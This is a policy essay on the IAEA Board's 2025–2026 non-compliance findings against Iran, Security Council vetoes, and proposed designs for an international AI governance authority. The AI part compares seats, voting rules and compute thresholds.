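In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 constitute non-compliance. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adopted on 10 June 2026, the Board only "recalls" that finding.

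The year matters because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined. The 2025 finding therefore cannot have rested on Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed buildings, as a finding made in 2026 could have.

It concerned much older events. Inspectors had concluded that Iran used undeclared nuclear material, or did undeclared nuclear work, at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The three sites were part of what the Board called an "undeclared, structured programme" that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it, and inspectors did not know where. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995–2000 was also missing.

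Iran insisted that it had declared everything it was required to. It could also argue that the Board closed its inquiry into past weapons work in December 2015, as part of that year's nuclear deal. But inspectors did not begin collecting the uranium particles at issue until 2019, and Iran then had six years to explain them. The Board cited inaccurate explanations and "extensive sanitization" of the sites.

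Iran's case resembles Egypt's in the age of the work, since some of Egypt's undeclared experiments were also decades old when the Board discussed them. But Iran's conduct during the investigation was much more like Syria's. The 2025 finding was consistent with the Board's own practice, and an outcome as mild as Egypt's would have been hard to defend.

The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, and that the agency's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. It then put off reporting the case to the Council, using the same wording about "timing and content" as in 2005.

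### Fifteen months of deferral

The strikes shifted the dispute to a stock of enriched uranium that inspectors have not been able to check since. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the agency estimated that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs by the agency's yardstick if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of it is at a single site.

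Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks, then agreed with the agency on a procedure for resuming inspections. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled that agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear facilities. On 10 June, the day the Board met to vote again, the United States launched new airstrikes on Iran, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026).

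| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | China, Russia, Burkina Faso | 11 | Found non-compliance, deferred the report |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | China, Russia, Niger | 12 | Demanded information on uranium stocks and bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | China, Russia, Niger | 10 | Recalled the finding, demanded information and access |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | China, Russia, Niger | 8 | Reported the case to the Security Council |

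The first two tallies come from AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) and JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*.

The September resolution would have passed without the designated members' votes. Russia and China hold two of the 13 designated seats and voted no, so at most 11 of the 23 yes votes came from designated members. At least 12 of the 22 elected members must therefore have voted yes, which is a majority even if the other 10 all voted no.

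The United States, Britain, France and Germany wrote the text, and thirteen other Board members co-sponsored it. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four countries argued that the Statute gave the Board a "mandatory obligation" to report non-compliance. They said the Board had deferred that obligation in June, September and November 2025, and again in March and June 2026.

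The sponsors treated mandatory reporting as something they could postpone, as the EU-3 had done before September 2005, so the decision to report was a political judgement about Iran's behaviour. That doesn't make it unfair to Iran, because Syria had no grace period between the finding and the report.

Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the report "lacks a legal basis". That is wrong if the 2025 finding stands, because Article XII.C requires the Board to report what it has found. Both countries voted to report Iran in 2006, when it had enriched hardly any uranium, but voted no twenty years later, when inspectors had lost track of enough material for ten bombs. They had other reasons, including the two attacks on Iran, but critics who suspect that alliances drive Western votes should suspect the same of Russia's and China's.

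### Can bombing excuse a refusal?

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran "has not been in non-compliance" and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, IntelliNews reported. That cannot be true of the three old sites, because the Board made its finding before the attacks began. His argument is much stronger for the missing enriched uranium.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments replied in November, citing Director General Rafael Grossi, that no technical obstacle remained. Rubble and unexploded bombs may well have made some buildings dangerous in 2025. That excuse is weaker after more than a year, although new fighting in 2026 renewed it.

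In June 2026 the Board asked Iran for access and for complete information about its stocks and facilities. Iran could supply the information without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel. But an attacker could use a list of uranium locations to choose targets, and Iran has been bombed twice by governments that sit on the Board or are close to those that do. Iran could reasonably worry about who sees the inspectors' reports even if it doesn't think the inspectors are spies.

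The safeguards agreement makes no exception for this worry. The Board has stressed that Iran cannot suspend or amend the agreement unilaterally, and a rule that let any threatened state hide its uranium would make the system fail when it was most needed. So Iran is probably in the wrong legally, though many governments in its position would find its reasons compelling. It could reduce the doubt by allowing more inspections at undamaged sites, but the four sponsors said it allowed no field inspections in the quarter before the September vote.

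The fairer complaint is that the Board's June 2026 resolution refers to material that the agency "has been unable to verify" without mentioning that two states had bombed the places where it was kept. Baghaei made the same objection to the September text.

### When the accused has nuclear weapons

A state that bombs another state's safeguarded plant does not breach its own safeguards agreement, because that agreement covers its own nuclear material and the attack diverts none of it. In any case, the United States has only a voluntary-offer agreement, and Israel's agreement covers only particular items. The procedure that took Iran to the Security Council therefore has no equivalent for the states that attacked Iran.

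The Board can pass a critical resolution, but this can only deplore an act and call on a state to stop. A finding of non-compliance requires a breached safeguards obligation, and it sends the case to the Security Council. Confusing the two makes the system look either more or less even-handed than it is.

The Board has repeatedly criticised Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. It passed its first resolution on the invasion on 3 March 2022, by 26 votes to 2. The next day, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, which has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. The Board passed three more resolutions by March 2024, calling on Russia to stop its actions at the plant, withdraw its personnel and return control to Ukraine. Russia and China voted against all four. Russia stayed at the plant, and support for the resolutions fell to 20 votes in 2024, with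 12 abstentions.

None of the four resolutions contained a finding of non-compliance, and it is hard to see how one could have. The uranium at Zaporizhzhia still falls under Ukraine's comprehensive safeguards agreement, so Ukraine must account for it, and any missing fuel would appear as a gap in Ukraine's accounts. But Ukraine cannot enter the plant, and Russia, which controls it, has no comparable duty to account for the uranium.

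The agency has still done useful work at the plant. It has kept experts there since September 2022, which it can do only with Russia's permission, and their reports on shelling and power cuts are among the few independent sources of information about the site.

The strikes on Iran drew a weaker response. At the General Conference in September 2025, Iran, Russia and China proposed a resolution against attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they withdrew it under American pressure, while the Conference adopted a resolution on Zaporizhzhia. The Conference had declared several times since the 1980s that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but applying that principle to the United States proved difficult.

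The agency went further in June 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under safeguards. The Board condemned the attack within a week, and the Security Council also condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favor. That autumn the General Conference suspended the agency's assistance to Israel. When the Conference rejected Israel's credentials a year later, the American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed away from the agency's work for several months. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, so other members had reason to keep that withdrawal in mind in 2025.

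Zaporizhzhia and the strikes on Iran differ technically. The occupied power plant holds fuel that could spread radiation over a wide area, and the danger there has lasted for years, while Iran's enrichment plants pose a much smaller radiation risk. Those differences would justify more attention to Zaporizhzhia, and perhaps stronger language, but not a resolution about inaccessible uranium that leaves out the bombing. Alliances explain the difference in treatment better than the technical factors do, and this is stronger evidence of partiality than anything in the safeguards findings.

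The Board could have notified the Security Council under Article III.B.4, its second route to the Council. That route requires no breach, and an attack on a safeguarded plant surely qualifies. Notification would have given the Council no new information, but the Council was also already receiving Grossi's reports on Iran when the Board voted in September 2026 to send it that case. The resolution's sponsors still thought the symbolism worthwhile.

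### What the veto protects

The United States has used its Security Council veto to protect Israel over Gaza, and no binding resolution against the strikes on Iran could pass without American consent. Russia can likewise veto any resolution on Zaporizhzhia. Iran has no veto, but Russia and China can use theirs on its behalf, as they did eight days after the Board's report.

On 17 September, the UN Security Council voted on a US proposal to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September. Eleven members voted for the extension and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

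The sanctions themselves had returned a year earlier. The Council had suspended its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, they would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the next month the Council rejected a draft that would have continued the relief (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

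Russia and China deny that this was valid. They argue that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, and that its expiry took the subject off the Council's agenda. In June 2026 they tried to stop the Council from meeting on Iran's sanctions, and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (United Nations). They can veto Council action, but the veto does not apply to procedural votes such as the one on whether to hold this discussion.

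The General Assembly has to debate every veto within ten working days, but it cannot override one. At the debate on 1 October, China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations". The EU replied that no state should keep the Council from functioning (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

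Later that month the Council met on the Board's report despite Russian and Chinese objections, according to Iranian state media (PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026)). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Grossi told the Board that the quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant, as Murphy reported on 19 November.

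The Security Council veto protects whichever side is content with the status quo. Russia and China can block new sanctions on Iran and the machinery for enforcing old ones, but they cannot repeal the old ones, because the United States, Britain or France would veto that. Western governments, in turn, cannot make Russia and China apply the existing sanctions. A non-nuclear-weapon state without a friend among the five permanent members would have no veto to protect it. Iran was close to that position in December 2006, when the Council unanimously imposed its first sanctions on the country.

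## Seats, votes and inspections in proposals for an AGI authority

Since 2023, people have used the phrase "IAEA for AI" for at least four different institutions:

- an inspectorate that checks AI developers against common safety standards
- a treaty that keeps the chips needed for advanced AI away from states that do not meet its conditions
- a laboratory that several governments run together
- a halt to advanced AI development that binds every country

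Only the inspectorate closely resembles the IAEA. The chip treaty is more like the NPT, and people usually compare the laboratory to CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. A worldwide halt goes further than the NPT, which let five states keep the nuclear weapons they had already built.

Three proposals contain enough detail to compare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores an inspectorate, a chip treaty and a laboratory as separate institutions. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) combines inspection, a ban on unauthorised projects and joint research in one body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American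 nonprofit. It is a draft treaty for a halt, intended to prevent AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task.

In the table, "AI-lacking states" are those that cannot build the most advanced AI on their territory.

| Design | Who gets a seat | How votes count | Who accepts inspection | What AI-lacking states give up | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Left open; probably American allies, without China | Left open | Companies and data centres with the largest projects | Little at first, beyond adopting common rules | Training, computing infrastructure, research |
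| Chip treaty | Left open; a few chip-producing states could start it | Left open | States that want many top chips | The freedom to buy such chips without certified rules | Chips, once certified |
| Allied laboratory | The United States and its allies | The United States decides after consulting the others | The laboratory and licensed users of its models | Possibly access to top chips, if the laboratory becomes their only buyer | Access to the models, for participants |
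| Halt | The United States and China, at first | By consensus | Anyone with more than a small cluster of AI chips | Large training projects and some AI research | Existing AI, monitored chips, no bill for the budget |
| Combined organisation | Every member state, plus companies and civil society | By weight, with two-thirds for critical decisions | AGI research facilities and large computing centres | Unauthorised AGI development | Technology, training and money |

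### Inspectors without a board

OpenAI made the best-known early suggestion in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most capable AI projects would eventually need an international authority, similar to the IAEA, that could inspect them, require audits and restrict deployment. They did not discuss which governments would run it.

A few months later Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check how well a government regulates its AI developers and leave the inspection of companies to that government. States could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Even a country with no AI developers might need a certificate, because its exporters use AI.

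Belfield's proposed agency would monitor companies and data centres itself. It would also spread AI's benefits through training and computing infrastructure, a task modelled on Article II of the IAEA Statute. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which test new models for their governments. The network of institutes in the paper covers ten countries and the EU, all wealthy.

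Belfield does not give this agency a board or a voting rule. An AI agency would need a body to decide whether a breach has occurred, as the IAEA's Board does, and governments would have to bargain over its seats much as they did over the Board's in 1956. China's place would be the hardest question. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, given China's rivalry with the United States and American fears of espionage.

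### Chips for states that qualify

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give the inspectors some leverage. Its members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A few producers could make this work, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers could not rely on stockpiles for long, since each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, because it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

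In one respect, this proposal is more open than the NPT, whose upper tier is closed to newcomers. Any state could qualify for chips by adopting the required rules, though few could afford to use that right fully. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 might need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

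Belfield acknowledges that critics may see the agreement as an "unfair divide", as they do the NPT, but replies that American export controls already restrict these chips and will probably continue, so the agreement would at least offer excluded states a way to regain access. This reply is convincing for China, which the controls are meant to cut off, but less so for large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which might have to meet new conditions to keep buying.

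Similar plans have drawn the same criticism. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), proposes that states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold key inputs from countries that stay out. Hatz notes that any such club of advanced states risks deepening global stratification.

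### A laboratory that one government leads

CERN gives each member state one vote in its council. Belfield does not think that would work for advanced AI, which has far more military value than particle physics, and considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". Belfield's proposed laboratory is a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme. Allies helped pay for the jet and got different levels of access to the technology, while the United States stayed in charge.

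Belfield considers three voting rules for the laboratory: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. Each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the American government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the other participants, who would "not have explicit decision-making rights within the project".

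This prediction about what Washington would accept is probably right, but it is hard to reconcile with Belfield's claim that an allied project would be more legitimate than a purely American one because several democratic governments would take part. Most of those governments would have no vote and could only complain or leave.

Some allies could credibly threaten to leave. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so losing either would hurt the laboratory. Belfield imagines the allies starting a rival project, though Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could hardly risk their American military protection to do so. A small ally with no special resource would have much less bargaining power.

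### A halt that two governments control

The 2025 draft would ban the largest training runs everywhere, including in the United States and China. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a similar moratorium, drawing on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2025 text describes in much more detail who would be in charge.

An Executive Council would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that would run the system. Its first members would be the United States and China. Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could admit other states, but the draft leaves the choice of states to negotiation.

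Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", which is in fact the IAEA's Board. The resemblance is slight, since none of the Board's 35 members has a veto. The proposed council is more like a UN Security Council with only two members, both permanent and each with a veto.

Other parties would have very little say. The draft creates no general assembly. Each party could send a representative to the division that classifies AI research as permitted, controlled or prohibited, and the council could invite selected parties to join its discussions.

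The duties, by contrast, are nearly equal. Every party must put its larger chip clusters in declared facilities, report them and accept continuous monitoring. The agreement leaves some room for lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and the drafters admit that this could look unfair. Models built before the agreement could stay in use, so states that already had good ones would keep that advantage.

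A medium-sized training run in any country, including the United States and China, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Only those two countries would have the power to refuse. A Brazilian university, for example, would need permission from both, but Brazil would have no say over a project in California. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments.

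The draft is weakest on cheating by the two leaders, the United States and China. A surprise inspection of a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft takes the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. A finding that a party broke the AI agreement would apparently need consensus as well.

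The drafters expect the two governments to watch each other through their own intelligence services. Article XII would let a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Any party could use this article in theory, but few could strike an American or Chinese data centre and expect that promise to be kept.

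The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. That precedent is discouraging, because the IAEA has been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium since. Bombing might work better against AI, because a wrecked data centre cannot train anything, whereas enriched uranium can survive an attack. But a bombed government might still expel the inspectors from its other sites.

In return for accepting the halt, AI-lacking states would get protection from a technology that the drafters believe could kill everyone. They could buy monitored chips and keep using existing AI, and only council members would pay for the regular budget. But they would need both leading powers to agree before they could buy the machines that make AI chips. States that stayed out would normally be refused AI chips, and would need the technical body's authorisation even for many ordinary chips.

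Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the United States and the agency. Taiwan would then have some of the heaviest duties under the proposed agreement without being a party to it.

The case for giving the United States and China control is that no halt could work without them. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also argue that a small council can change the rules quickly. These arguments justify requiring American and Chinese consent to the main limits, but they do not explain why other parties should have no vote on matters such as who heads the technical body.

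### Votes weighted by capability

Christoph offers the most detailed voting formula, for a proposed organisation called IAIGO. In its General Assembly, states with advanced AI would get 100 base votes each, those in a middle tier 50 and the rest 25. The top tier would get extra votes for technological contributions and the middle tier extra votes for population. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all votes, and no member or coalition could exercise more than 40 per cent.

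The text does not specify which states belong in each tier or how many extra votes they could earn, and these gaps matter. Suppose 193 states joined, with 10 in the top tier, 40 in the middle and 143 at the bottom.

| | States | Base votes | Share of all base votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 10 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Middle tier | 40 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Bottom tier | 143 | 3,575 | 53% |
| Companies and civil society | – | 200 | 3% |

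On base votes alone, the ten leading states could not block a critical decision. If the middle tier got no extra votes, each of the ten would need about 189 extra votes for the group to reach the one-third share needed to block. The balance of power would therefore depend mostly on the number of extra votes, which the proposal does not specify. Population would also count only in the middle tier, so a bottom-tier country of 200 million people would have the same 25 votes as an island of 10,000.

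The 40 per cent cap would also have to apply only to formal blocs. If it covered any group of states voting the same way, nothing could pass, because even a procedural decision needs more than half the votes. In the example above, a cap on formal blocs would restrain the poorest states if they organised as a bloc, while the ten leading states would be well below it.

An Executive Council would enforce the rules. Leading AI nations and companies would sit on it alongside rotating members from other regions. Members would serve three-year terms, with at most two in a row. The proposal does not make clear whether that limit applies to countries or to their representatives. If it applies to countries, the United States and China would have to leave after six years, unlike the IAEA's designated members.

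Christoph gives the council "qualified majorities rather than vetoes" to prevent gridlock, without specifying the majority. But a later passage on emergencies refers to "the usual consensus requirement", which would give every member a veto. The "Model Treaty Text" appendix is a summary and contains no clauses that could settle the point. Whichever rule the council used, vetoes would still apply if a state defied the organisation, because Christoph relies on the UN Security Council for support against that state.

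This proposal is more specific about benefits than the others. A Global Equity Fund would pay for research centres and training in developing countries. Development banks would provide 40 per cent of the money, and rich states and companies would provide the rest. Early projects would include teaching software for rural schools in South Asia and malaria diagnosis in Africa. These projects are useful but involve fairly simple AI, while the major powers would get preferential access to the organisation's most advanced research facilities.

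### How large a project would inspectors visit?

The burden of inspection depends heavily on where each proposal sets its threshold, usually measured by the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. For scale, the last column shows how long a training run at each threshold would take on 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The times assume the same chip settings that Scher and colleagues use.

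| Rule | Operations | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate: extra scrutiny begins | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| Halt: training banned | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| Combined organisation: reporting begins | 9 × 10²² | 2 months |
| Halt: approval needed | 10²² | 1 week |

At Belfield's threshold, inspectors could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and most countries would have nothing to inspect. Under the draft halt, the approval rule would apply to universities and small firms in many countries. Christoph's threshold is also low for a rule about AGI, since OpenAI's GPT-3 used more than three times as much computing in 2020.

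These computing thresholds go out of date. The IAEA's measure for plutonium has stayed useful because the amount needed for a first bomb does not shrink much from year to year. By contrast, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. An AI authority would have to keep lowering its limits to cover the same level of AI, so the voting rule for changing them would be one of its most important.

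Under the draft halt agreement, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by withholding approval. The ban on research into more efficient training should slow the rate at which limits become outdated, but it is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

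### Does the nuclear model fit?

The idea of an IAEA for AI drew criticism as soon as it became popular in 2023. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House were among the early critics. Belfield groups the objections into three claims: that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed.

Belfield's answer to the first is that testing new models will produce evidence about how dangerous they are. Shared evidence may not be enough, though. Hatz discusses work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve an American lead. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop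 the spread of weapons. China could repeat the Soviet Union's objection against the allied laboratory. The draft halt would be easier to defend in Beijing, because the United States would give up its lead.

Belfield replies to the concern about software that inspectors can find the enormous, visible data centres needed to train the largest models. That is convincing for training, but a finished model is a file that people can copy and run elsewhere. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough to advance superintelligence much on their own, but warned that more capable ones would require controls on the use of AI as well as on its training. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so an agreement written today would probably need those more intrusive controls.

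Belfield credits the IAEA with building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance, so it is too sweeping to say the agency has failed. But it could not prevent the attacks on Iran or make Iran cooperate afterwards, and an AI inspectorate would have the same weakness.

Hatz also notes that AI is a general-purpose technology while a nuclear weapon has one use, that private companies lead AI development, and that its course is fast and hard to predict. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it can help even where the technologies differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. This defence is sensible, but it supports studying how states bargained over inspection and control much more than it supports copying the IAEA's structure.

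### What exists in December 2026

No international body can license, inspect or stop an AI project. The UN has set up two bodies that can study and discuss AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

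The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN member states, in which companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. AI-lacking states have an equal place in both, but neither can give orders to an AI developer.

Smaller groups have made voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

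Two weeks later, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

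## Could an AGI authority make the divide permanent?

An AGI authority could start out unequal and still do little lasting harm if states could later move up a tier or rewrite its rules. The argument that it would instead entrench the divide between AI-possessing and AI-lacking states has five premises:

1. The founding seats go to the AI-possessing states.
2. Those states decide who qualifies for such seats later.
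3. AI-lacking states renounce the development of advanced AI.
4. They cannot enforce what the possessors promise them in return.
5. Changing the rules requires the consent of the states that gain from them.

No nuclear institution combines all five. At the IAEA, advanced states hold lasting seats and vote on who gets them next, but a country renounces nothing by joining, and no single state can veto an amendment to the Statute. The NPT has no board, but it has the renunciation, an unenforceable disarmament promise, and an amendment rule that gives each of the five nuclear-weapon states a veto. A single authority that both distributed seats and imposed duties, as Christoph's combined organisation would, could combine all five.

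Whether an AGI authority would make the divide permanent depends mostly on whether states renounce development and how the authority's rules can be amended. A state with little voice in the authority can still catch up if it remains free to build, as China did in nuclear technology long before it joined the IAEA in 1984. Even a state that has renounced development can regain that freedom if members can change the rules over the objections of the states that have AGI.

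### The IAEA's formula applied to AI

Governments could copy the IAEA Statute's rule on board seats, replacing "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence". The outgoing board would then designate the ten members most advanced in AI, add the most advanced member of any area that had none of the ten, and leave 22 seats for election. The simplest measure of advancement would be the AI computing power located in each country.

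By that measure, the United States is clearly first and China second. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but many of them are weaker models.

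The ranking below China is much less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal, but its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* places most of Europe's current AI computing in the Nordic countries and projects that France will lead Europe by 2031, followed by Norway and Germany. The names below, apart from the United States and China, are therefore informed guesses.

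| Area | Lasting seats | Why | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | United States | Among the ten | None |
| Latin America | Brazil | Leads its area | 5 |
| Western Europe | Three of France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom | Among the ten | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Poland or Russia | Leads its area | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | Leads its area | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India, United Arab Emirates | Among the ten | 2 |
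| South East Asia and the Pacific | Malaysia | Among the ten | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan, South Korea | Among the ten | 1 |
| Floating between areas | None | – | 2 |

This gives 13 lasting seats and 22 elected ones, as on the real Board. Seven to nine of the 13 states with lasting seats would be the same as at the IAEA today. Canada might not rank among the ten, and it would then be without a seat, because the formula gives North America no elected ones.

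The list also depends on what the board measures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a computer's location does not show who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the board counted computing power by location, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia would help Malaysia win a seat without giving its government much control over the machines.

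*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found the same problem across the industry. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. A board that counted chip-making would favour Taiwan, where one company makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But Taiwan could not join a body open only to UN members.

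The formula would give most of the lasting seats to states that cannot build the most advanced AI, whatever measure it used. The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022. The other 11 states could share at most 18 per cent, an average of under 2 per cent each. If the board decided by simple majority, the two leaders could lose a vote by 33 to 2.

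The IAEA's seating rule alone would therefore not put the AI-possessing states in charge. They would also need vetoes or weighted votes, and the draft halt treaty gives its two founding council members a veto. The first premise is likely to hold because the AI-possessing states would bargain for more than the IAEA offers its designated members.

### Seats for different interests

One way to stop the leaders from dominating the founding board is to reserve seats for countries with different interests. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, does this on its 36-member Council. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters of the same minerals from land. Six go to developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked and island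 states, and the other 18 are distributed to keep the regions balanced.

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it has to vote on a question of substance, it needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority within any one of four groups (consumers, investors, exporters and developing countries) can block the decision.

An AI version could have separate groups for the states with the most computing power, the suppliers of chips and chip-making machines, the hosts of foreign data centres, and the AI-lacking states. The AI-lacking group could then block a rule that harmed it, though it could not pass rules alone. But three members of a four-state group of leaders could also block any reform, so this remedy for unequal founding seats would make the rules harder to change.

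The Seabed Authority also has a privilege tied to a fixed date. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining provisions, largely to win over the United States. They reserved a seat among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Law of the Sea Convention took effect. The United States has never joined, but if it did, it could claim the seat even after another economy had overtaken its own.

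### Who qualifies next

Nuclear rankings have changed slowly enough that all ten states seated as the most advanced in 1957 are still on the IAEA Board. AI is changing much faster, at least for users. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results probably deserve more weight,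 because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Even ten months is short by treaty standards. If an authority sorted states into tiers by the capability of the models they could run, its list would be out of date within a year.

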